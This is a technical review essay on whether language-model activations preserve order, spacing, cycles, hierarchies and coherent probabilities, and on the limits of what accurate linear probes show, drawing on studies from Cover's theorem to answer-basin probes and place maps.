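*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) tests whether activations preserve order in a setting where the true ranks are known. Singh gave 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary items a hidden ranking and trained small one-layer transformers to compare only neighbours, such as the third item with the fourth. Singh then tested the models on pairs that were further apart. When the models got these right, the items' vectors lay in rank order along their first principal component, the direction in which they varied most. For 15 items, the correlation between position and rank was 0.96. This direction was found without using the ranks, so the order was not produced by fitting a probe to them. However, both the accuracy and the linear arrangement deteriorated with further training.

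Singh then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The correlation with rank was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. Singh is inconsistent about size words such as "tiny" and "enormous", placing their correlation between these two in one passage and above that of the digits in another. The digits line up along the second principal component because "0" sits far from the others on the first. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small models, because the ranks partly determine which of several components is chosen as the best.

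A correlation is also the wrong statistic for order. If ten items get the positions 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10 and 9, the correlation with rank is 0.94, although five of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. If nine items sit at 1 to 9 and the tenth at 1,000, every pair is in the right order, but the correlation is only 0.53. For a claim about order, we need the share of pairs in the right order, which is the figure Grand and colleagues gave for animal sizes.

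The directions for digits, sizes and months were nearly at right angles. So even if the activations preserve the order within each domain, Qwen has no single direction for "more" that would let us compare a digit with a size.

Some researchers think a model only needs to preserve order. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model shares a person's concept of size if its size score moves in the same direction as the person's. If the person thinks a change makes an apple larger, the model's score must go up, by any amount. The paper extends this to pairs of different objects by treating one as a changed version of the other. Formally, whenever the person's scores satisfy s(x) < s(y), the model's scores must satisfy c(x) < c(y).

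This is an ordinal standard, because if a model's scores pass, so does any increasing function of them. It is slightly weaker than requiring a homomorphism when there are ties, because the model can still pass if it ranks one apple above another that the person considers equal.

Barbiero and colleagues do not require the activations to preserve amounts, arguing that magnitudes are conventional even for people, who can use different units. But changing the unit preserves the ratios between lengths, so the existence of different units justifies ignoring the unit but not the spacing. If people can compare the gaps between sizes, a model that preserves only the order is missing part of their concept.

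### Spacing

Spacing is hard to test because a model can space items in its activations even when the training data only rank them. Singh proves this for a simplified version of the small transformers. Suppose training requires neighbouring items to be at least some fixed distance apart along one direction, and a penalty keeps the vectors short. The shortest vectors that meet the requirement then lie on a straight line with equal gaps. The items were arbitrary tokens that had only ranks, so the even spacing comes from the penalty. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from this line that the model represents the items as evenly spaced.

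In the trained models, the items at the two ends were further from their neighbours than the theory predicts. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each. But the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal gaps, so the wider gaps at the ends need another explanation.

The method that Barbiero and colleagues use to build a size score also imposes a spacing on the scores. It looks for weights that make the scores of every ordered pair of objects differ by exactly 1. Three objects ordered by size can't satisfy this, because the gap between the first and the last must equal the sum of the other two gaps. If all three pairs count equally, the closest fit makes the two inner gaps 2/3 and the outer one 4/3, so the scores are evenly spaced whatever the sizes of the objects.

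Singh reports two further signs of a mental number line like the one psychologists attribute to people and animals. Items further apart in rank were further apart along the principal component, and the models were more confident when comparing them. The first follows from the order, since any stretch of a line is longer than the parts it contains. The second is more informative, because the confidence comes from the model's output and not from a line the researcher drew. We could use confidence to compare the gaps between items. If the model is at least as confident about a and b as about a′ and b′, and at least as confident about b and c as about b′ and c′, it should be at least as confident about a and c as about a′ and c′. Singh reports only that confidence generally rises with distance. Many sets of confidences would show that rise and still break this rule.

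Straight-line distances between activations can mislead as well. If points a, b and c lie in that order on a line, the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c, but on a curve it is less. For example, points at 0, 45 and 90 degrees on a circle of radius 1 are each 0.77 from the next, but the outer two are 1.41 apart instead of the 1.53 they would be on a line. Cacioli's finding that gaps between activations match ratios better than differences is therefore evidence about which of the two descriptions fits better, but it doesn't yet establish an interval scale for size or duration.

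### Cycles

Months had the weakest correlation in Singh's results, possibly because they form a cycle, which a line cannot preserve. But a low correlation doesn't show that the activations for months form a ring, because activations with no order would also produce one.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles directly. They grouped the directions found by sparse autoencoders and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups for days and months formed circles in calendar order. The circles reappeared when the models did sums such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday sums and 125 of 144 month sums right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation from one day's place on the circle to another's,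 the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday sums right despite having a circle, so a model cannot always use a structure that its activations preserve.

The useful evidence for a ring is that neighbouring days are close together. Finding a linear map that takes each day to the next tells us little, because such a map exists whenever the seven days' vectors are linearly independent, however they are arranged. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked for closeness without a probe, by finding the shortest round trip through the seven average activations, using distances in the full space. The shortest trip followed the calendar in every case they fitted. This is unlikely to be luck, because seven points have 360 possible round trips, ignoring starting point and direction.

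The days of the week therefore keep their cyclic order, but the steps between consecutive days are only roughly equal. In Llama 3.1 8B they range from 44 to 60 degrees, whereas equal steps would be 51.4 degrees.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. If the circle preserved time of day, a point halfway between two days would represent roughly midnight. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of a similar size.

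They also ran prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. Llama's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the activations do encode time of day, but off the ring.

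Uncertainty about the day does not fill the gaps either. When a prompt was changed from "always on Monday" towards an even split with another day, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of round the ring. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven separate clusters.

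So the mapping preserves the cyclic order of the seven days, and "halfway between Monday and Tuesday" describes a point on the curve that a researcher drew through them. Days may be a special case, since there is a word for each day but none for the points in between. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Hierarchies

Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so every dog is an animal. Category inclusion is transitive, like a ranking, but it leaves many pairs unordered, such as dogs and cats.

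Park and colleagues derived a geometry for hierarchical relations between concepts, such as a mammal being a kind of animal. They tested it on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each concept from the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", so moving from "animal" to "mammal" doesn't change how strongly the vector represents "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero.

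The models came close to this prediction, but so do meaningless concepts. Suppose that n words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, as random vectors in a large space nearly are. Let p be the average of all n vectors, and let c be the average of m of them. Then p·p = n × 1/n² = 1/n, and p·c = m × 1/(nm) = 1/n. Therefore p·(c − p) = 0, so p is at right angles to c − p whatever the words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that the right angles are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and finds the same geometry in untrained models.

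Park replied that the team had seen this effect in its own control. A group such as dog, sandwich and running, placed inside a larger group that adds France, scientist and diamond, also gives right angles. To test whether meaning contributes, the team split the data when estimating the vectors, so that a concept no longer automatically included the words of the concepts below it. This is the right kind of remedy, because if p and c share no words and the words are random, p·c is zero and p·(c − p) is negative. The right angle then remains only if mammal words that were not used to estimate p still point partly along it.

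*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2B, estimating each concept from an independently chosen 70% of its words. The angles were again close to right angles, while pairing concepts with the wrong parents gave very different results. This contrast is weak evidence that meaning plays a role, because shared words alone could produce much of it. Two independent samples of 70% still overlap heavily, whereas a wrong parent usually shares few or no words with the child.

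Nava and Wyart's main result is that the geometry can arise from how often words appear near each other in text. Words separated by fewer links in WordNet appear together more often, and the effect fades roughly exponentially with the number of links. They prove that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern both in word2vec, which learns only from which words occur together, and in Gemma. Vectors computed from the fitted exponential curve alone also reproduced the near-right angles. So the geometry does not show that the model has any special machinery for hierarchies.

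For our question, the origin of a structure doesn't matter if the structure is there. But the result raises a doubt about which relation the model preserves. Unlike "every a is a b", the number of links between two words is symmetric. In the chain organism, animal, bird, neighbouring words are one link apart and the end words are two links apart, and turning the chain upside down doesn't change these distances. In a larger tree, we can use distances to find the top, because the branches meet there, but a test of inclusion should check direction explicitly.

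*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations preserve the hierarchy of concepts. It scores each concept on a list of attribute directions and counts concept a as a kind of b if a scores high enough on b's attributes. Compared with WordNet, this gave F1 scores of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals in LLaMA and 75.6 for foods in Gemma, both well above the scores for random directions. If the errors are evenly divided, an F1 of 77 means that the method misses roughly a quarter of WordNet's inclusions and that roughly a quarter of the inclusions it predicts are wrong. These results support a tendency to preserve the hierarchy but rule out a homomorphism.

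Zhang and colleagues tested whether the directions found by sparse autoencoders preserve a human hierarchy. They used 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. Their main hierarchy was based on spelling, where the nesting is beyond dispute because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They assigned each prefix the direction that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering 70% of the tokens with that prefix. They then checked whether the tokens that activated the narrower prefix's direction were a strict subset of those that activated the wider prefix's direction.

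Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs passed. In 39% of the pairs, both prefixes were matched to the same direction. The two-way condition for a homomorphism rules this out, just as it rules out giving every animal the number 7. In another 29%, neither set contained the other. For instance, the prefix "tw" came under "w" instead of "t", because many directions respond to a letter near the start of a word rather than at the very start. Hierarchies of meaning failed in similar ways, with the days of the week mostly falling outside the direction for time.

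The autoencoders did have a hierarchy of their own. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of directions in which a fairly specific one covered most of the other's tokens, and found that 70% of the pairs were real cases of a kind and a sub-kind, such as news media and Reuters or CNN. So most of the human hierarchy is missing from the autoencoders, but some of what replaces it makes sense. The result depends on allowing each concept only one direction and on the 70% rule. It also concerns only how the autoencoders divide up the activations, and the activations themselves could still preserve the hierarchy.

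Building a suitable geometry into a model does not guarantee that its activations preserve the relations between concepts. Some models of images and text use hyperbolic space, which expands fast enough with distance from the centre to fit a branching tree easily. General concepts should sit near the centre and specific ones further out. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examined trained models of this kind and found that their geometry differed from ordinary flat geometry by at most 2.2% locally. Using the vectors' lengths as well as the angles between them did not detectably improve predictions of distance in the concept tree.

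### Combinations of attributes

Many claims about directions assume that attributes add up. If there is a "verb" direction, then turning a noun into a verb should add the same vector to every word. For the words "walk" and "run", this means

h(walk, verb) − h(walk, noun) = h(run, verb) − h(run, noun).

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far activations depart from this. They took 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the activations and split the average into parts:

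M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall average, α is what stays the same for a word in both classes, β is what all words in a class share, and γ is the interaction, or the remainder. If attributes only add, γ is zero. The researchers computed each part on two separate halves of the data and kept only what was consistent across both, so that they would not mistake random variation for an interaction.

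In the later layers of six models, the interaction made up 10–25% of the structure for nouns and verbs and about 5–9% for subjects and objects. In the first layer it was below 1%. For nouns and verbs, the part that all words in a class share made up 4–8%, so the change from noun to verb depends more on the word than on anything common to all verbs. After removing the shared direction, Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy.

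Some of this may come from the networks rather than the language. The researchers trained small networks with a standard non-linear step on an artificial language in which attributes did add, and an interaction still appeared in 45% of runs. But in the widest of those networks, the interaction was typically around half a percent, far less than in the language models.

As a test of additivity, this result is stricter than conjoint measurement, which starts from a ranking and so allows us to rescale the numbers to make them add. For example, a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 6 has an interaction, because moving to the second column adds 1 in the first row and 3 in the second. Taking logarithms removes the interaction, because the move always doubles the number. Activations can't be rescaled as freely, since later layers take weighted sums of the entries as they stand. So the equation above fails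 for these words, but a ranking derived from the same activations could still be additive. The test is also more lenient in one way, because two classes are too few to test double cancellation, which needs at least three levels of each attribute.

### Similarity

Researchers often compare distances between activations with human ratings of similarity. In doing so, they assume that human similarity behaves like a distance. The distance from anything to itself is zero, distance is the same in both directions, and going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b (the triangle inequality).

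Tversky (1977) presented evidence against all of these in *Features of Similarity*. Of 69 people, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". For the triangle inequality, Tversky pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. This example is less decisive than the asymmetry, because adding a constant to every distance can restore the inequality without changing how the pairs rank, but cannot remove an asymmetry. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

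Tversky's alternative treats things as sets of features. The similarity of a to b is the weight of the features they share, minus a multiple of the weight of those only a has, minus another multiple of the weight of those only b has. Suppose the shared features weigh 3 in total, those only a has weigh 1, and those only b has weigh 5, and the multiples are 0.8 for the first-named thing and 0.2 for the second. Then a's similarity to b is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, and b's similarity to a is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2. With these multiples, the less distinctive thing is more similar to the more distinctive one than the reverse.

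The usual measures, straight-line distance and the cosine of the angle between two vectors, are the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can make them preserve asymmetric judgements of similarity. But attention heads can compute asymmetric relations, since they transform the two activations differently before multiplying them. A model's activations may therefore preserve human similarity judgements in a form that cosines cannot detect. A good match between cosines and human ratings often depends on the researcher first averaging the ratings for the two directions.

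### Degrees of belief

Logic gives beliefs a structure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a language model a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Only coherence concerns relations among the things represented, which here are statements.

Degrees of belief are usually considered coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and if two statements exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti gave a version for comparisons. If C excludes both A and B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". Any ranking that probabilities fit must meet this condition, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg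 showed in 1959 that a ranking based on only five basic outcomes can satisfy de Finetti's conditions even when no probabilities fit it.

If the comparisons are rich enough, they determine a unique probability for each statement, given that certainty is 1 and impossibility is 0. We can then meaningfully say that one statement is twice as likely as another, which we could not do with a score that only ranks statements.

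A probe for truth typically computes x = w·h + b from an activation h and converts x to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). These numbers can be probabilities only if those for a statement and its negation add up to 1. This requires the two values of x to be equal in size and opposite in sign, so the two activations must lie equally far from the probe's boundary, on opposite sides. A probe that gives 0.9 to "an elephant is larger than a mouse" and 0.4 to its negation classifies both correctly, but the two numbers add up to 1.3, so they are not coherent probabilities.

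We cannot detect this kind of problem by measuring accuracy. Suppose we square all the outputs of a perfectly coherent probe. Outputs of 0.3 for a statement and 0.7 for its negation become 0.09 and 0.49, which no longer add up to 1. But if we also lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, every statement stays on the same side of it, so accuracy is unchanged.

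## What does a successful probe establish?

A probe can be accurate even when the structure in its outputs comes from the probe and is absent from the model. The more easily this can happen, the weaker the evidence an accurate probe provides about the model.

### Why some mapping always exists

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. We know how its parts are arranged, he thought, but nothing about the parts themselves or the relation that arranges them. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would be almost no knowledge at all.

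Suppose that Ann knows Ben, Carl and Dora, who don't know each other. We can define a relation among a teapot, a coin, a leaf and a brick that holds between two of them whenever one is the teapot. If we pair Ann with the teapot and the other people with the other objects, the two relations match exactly, so the objects and the people have the same structure. This works for any four objects and any structure, because we can define a relation by listing whichever pairs we want. So if we know only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, all we learn about the collection is that it has enough members. Newman concludes that a claim about structure is important only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

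Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, reply that a relation is more than a list of pairs. Scientists who specify a physical relation and then investigate which things stand in it can learn something substantial. Requiring that a network's later layers could compute the relation similarly rules out relations that exist only as lists. But the claim that some weighted sum of an activation's entries separates big animals from small ones still has Newman's problem, because there are so many possible weighted sums.

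Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for how serious this is. Suppose we label each of p stimuli "big" or "small", which we can do in 2ᵖ ways. A linear probe fits a labelling if its boundary has all the big stimuli on one side and all the small ones on the other. If the activations have d dimensions and are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on a line), the number of labellings that some probe fits is

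2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary fits a labelling of the old points, that labelling extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a fitting boundary can pass through the new point, because shifting the boundary slightly to one side or the other gives the new point either label. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the count for p + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for p points in d dimensions plus the count for p points in d − 1. For example,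 three points have 8 separable labellings in a plane and 6 on a line, so four points in a plane have 8 + 6 = 14.

When there are d + 1 points or fewer, the formula gives 2ᵖ, so a probe can fit every labelling. With 4,000 stimuli and activations of 4,096 dimensions, we could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still find a probe that classifies every stimulus correctly. The share of labellings that a probe can fit is one half at 8,194 stimuli and about one in two thousand at 8,500.

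A perfect fit to 4,000 stimuli also implies nothing about the next one. A probe can fit any labelling of 4,001 points, so some probes that fit the first 4,000 will classify the new stimulus as big and others will classify it as small. Cover calls such a stimulus ambiguous. If the labels are random, his formula implies that about half of new stimuli are still ambiguous when there are three times as many training stimuli as dimensions.

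### Four defences

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing the probe on new stimuli. If the labels were coin tosses, the probe would get about half of the new stimuli right, however well it fitted the old ones. So if a probe correctly classifies 450 of 500 new animals by size, the activations contain a regularity that correlates with size.

The new stimuli must not repeat the labelled words from the training set, though. If "elephant" appears in both sets, even in different sentences, the probe can succeed by recognising the word and recalling its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise words in this way. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the *control task*, they gave each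 word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
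| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one learns the nonsense task nearly as well. Using fewer training sentences or penalising large weights also made non-linear probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not consistently make them more selective, though it was then the most popular way to restrain probes. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

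Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task. An activation usually records which word the model is reading, and the random tag depends only on the word. A high control score may therefore reflect how easily the word can be identified from the activation, as well as the power of the probe.

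*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks. They are most informative when researchers design them to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes did better on the real labels. Performance was measured as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success gets the higher score, a statistic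 that suits an ordinal scale. On average, this share was 0.284 higher with the real labels for Llama 3.1 8B's probes and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B's.

A third defence is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the model did not acquire the structure in training. This was true of the right angles that *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found in untrained models. *Pareto Probing* (2020) compares language models such as BERT with random vectors and with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. It argues that "toyish" probing tasks reveal little about how much more BERT captures than these baselines do.

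The fourth is to limit the probe's complexity. If an activation keeps all the information in the input, Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Some researchers nevertheless prefer complex probes, because these give better estimates of how much information about a concept the activations contain. For a claim about structure, however, we need to know which relation the activations preserve, and limiting the probe is a way of specifying the relation in advance. (A matching theorem creates the same need for limits when the evidence comes from interventions.)

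The choice of limit also needs a reason. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of probes should stay the same when we rewrite the activations in different coordinates, since two networks can do the same computation in different coordinates. Linear probes meet this condition for any invertible linear change. For instance, if we double one entry of every activation, we can halve the probe's weight on that entry and get the same output. Probes that can read only one entry do not meet the condition, because a rotation can spread that entry's information over many entries.

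### When something else orders the items the same way

A probe that passes all four checks has found a regularity that the model acquired in training and that is easy to read from its activations. The regularity may still have little to do with the concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this objection on the grounds that correlations are easy to find.

Suppose a probe ranks twenty new animals perfectly by size, and their order by weight is the same. The mapping is then a homomorphism for both relations, and to choose between them we need animals whose order by size differs from their order by weight. A random-label control or a comparison with an untrained network will not help, because weight could be a real, learned and easily readable feature of the activations.

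In September 2026, Yu, Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on directions for correctness, safety and social bias (*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*). They considered the alternative that these directions track how likely the model is to give an answer. A model can reach the answer "12" through many different texts, some showing working and some not. The researchers call the set of all texts that give the same answer an *answer basin*, and the total probability of those texts the basin's *mass*. If 40 of 64 sampled responses end in 12, the mass of that answer is about 0.63. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated the masses from the model's scores for the option letters, averaging over different orders of the options so that a preference for a particular letter, such as A, would not affect the estimates.

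Their hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, one direction should track how concentrated the masses are, measured by the sum of their squares. This is the probability that two independent responses agree. Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.34. After an answer, another direction w should rank the answers to each question by mass, so that for any two answers a and b with different masses,

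w·h(a) > w·h(b) if and only if m(a) > m(b),

where h(a) is the average activation at the end of answer a and m(a) is its mass. This is a homomorphism for order, but only within a question. It doesn't say how an answer to one question compares with an answer to another.

The main experiments used four pretrained models (Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B). The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social stereotypes), SafetyBench (safety) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Probes for concentration correctly ordered 63–78% of pairs of new questions, where chance is 50%.

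To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. They chose pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one for the *aligned* condition, and much less for the *conflict* condition. The labels marked the correct answer as correct in both conditions. They used each probe to choose answers to the same new questions, and compared it with a baseline that chooses the answer to whose words the model assigns the highest average probability. The aligned probes did better than the baseline and the conflict probes did worse for all four models on ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench.

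If the probes had found a direction for correctness that was independent of mass, the choice of pairs should have made little difference. But a probe that falls below the baseline may still pick correct answers more often than chance. On ARC-Challenge, the baseline is right 50–65% of the time, while guessing is right 25% of the time.

Another set of probes never saw a correct answer in training. Each of 100 training questions supplied two wrong answers, the one with the most mass and the one with the least, and the probe learned to tell which had more. These probes ranked 80–83% of pairs of answers to new ARC-Challenge questions correctly by mass, and 69–74% on SafetyBench. They also picked out correct answers:

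| Model | ARC-Challenge: baseline (%) | ARC-Challenge: trained on wrong answers (%) | SafetyBench: baseline (%) | SafetyBench: trained on wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 78 | 55 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 | 81 | 52 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 83 | 52 | 67 |

The baseline is easy to beat because it scores each answer without showing the model the other options. Even so, a probe that picks the correct answer to 83% of new questions would normally pass as a correctness probe, but this one had learned only which of two wrong answers the model preferred.

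The mathematics results are less one-sided. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which reasoned step by step. In the conflict condition, an average of 26 responses gave the correct answer and 102 gave the wrong one. The conflict probe still chose a correct response for 133 of 188 new questions, compared with 148 for the aligned probe. A probe that read only mass would have learned from the conflict pairs to prefer answers the model gave less often, so it should have done badly on any question the model usually gets right. The conflict probe therefore probably found something else that correlates with correctness. Both conditions also beat the baseline on these problems with Gemma 3 4B.

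The steering half of the study used only Gemma 3 4B, on BBQ and SafetyBench. Yu and colleagues subtracted the activation for the wrong answer from the activation for the correct one, averaged the differences over aligned questions, and added a small multiple of that average while the model scored answers to other questions. The vector was meant to promote correct answers, but it favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, correct or wrong, raising that probability by a larger factor than the other answer's.

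Sharpening the probabilities the model assigns to the answers would have this effect. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, whichever answer is correct.

The vector's direction also depended on mass. Yu and colleagues built one vector from 80 aligned pairs and another from 80 conflict pairs, subtracting wrong from correct in both cases. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto the plane in which the pairs vary most, though they may be less opposed in the full space. A useful further test would be to build a vector from equal numbers of aligned and conflict pairs, because the effect of mass should largely cancel and leave whatever is due to correctness.

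These results make it hard to accept that a correctness probe measures correctness unless its makers have tested it on questions that the model tends to get wrong. The results for safety and bias are narrower than they sound. The labels on BBQ and SafetyBench also mark which option is correct, so the study concerns directions for correctly answering questions about safety and stereotypes. A direction for harmful requests, for example, could behave differently.

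The study also does not separate mass from what the model takes to be true. Models usually give the answers that their internal evidence supports, so an answer may have high mass because the model treats it as correct. In the conflict pairs, a direction for what the model believes would favour the wrong answer, just as mass does. Separating the two would require cases in which the likeliest answer is not the one the model has reason to believe, such as when a user asks it to answer falsely.

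The evidence supports an approximate ordinal scale of answer mass within each question, but not a scale of correctness, on which all correct answers should score above all wrong ones. Answer mass is not an obvious alternative for concepts that are not properties of answers, such as the size of an animal or the day of the week, so researchers have to look for other alternatives, such as how common a word is.

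### A map of places

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports one of the best-known probing results and identifies an alternative explanation for it. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of its name. On places not used in training, the probe for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had an R² of 0.91, meaning its predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the true coordinates. A non-linear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. Other researchers have since found similar geographic maps in 17 models.

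An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), compared its probes with ones trained on shuffled targets. Gurnee and Tegmark's alternative would pass that check easily. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and nothing else about location, so that places in Kenya have the activation (1, 0, 0), places in Egypt (0, 1, 0) and places in Norway (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights (1, 27, 62) then gives every place the latitude of the middle of its country. The resulting map would look good, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights. The activations would support only a nominal scale, because they would record which country a place is in but not where that country is.

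To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. Each place's error was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. Predictions for the missing countries tended to lie in the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They acknowledge that broader categories could also explain the result. For instance, a direction in the model's activations for Scandinavia would help the probe place Norway from Sweden and Denmark.

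Another test would adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by moving each country, with all its places, to a random position on the globe. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, a probe should learn the scrambled map about as well as the real one.

The evidence so far supports an approximate ordinal scale, on which activations tend to preserve which of two places is further north or further east. If activations also preserved the spacing of latitudes along one direction, a probe trained with one country left out would still have the right unit and zero for that country. The probe's errors in distance there mean that the spacing is uneven or that its weights partly reflect country membership, and either would undermine an interval scale. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the few directions in which the activations varied most. As they added directions, the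 predicted order of places became accurate much sooner than the predicted coordinates did.

An interval scale would be wrong for longitude because longitude wraps around at 180°. Fiji is at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west, so they are 10 degrees apart on the globe but 350 degrees apart on the probe's scale.

### Numeric self-reports

We can check a probe for places against their known coordinates. We have no such check for a model's happiness, so researchers sometimes ask the model to rate it instead. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for four concepts (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each concept, they instructed the model to respond in two opposite ways, such as sadly and happily, and took the difference between the average activations as the probe's direction. They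 then recorded 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate branch of the conversation for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores taken just before the question. Of the 32 combinations of model and concept, 13 showed a significant positive association, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the start of the model's answer instead, 19 combinations showed such an association, and the probe explained 13.6%. But the question had shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response shifted it by just as much. The later reading may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

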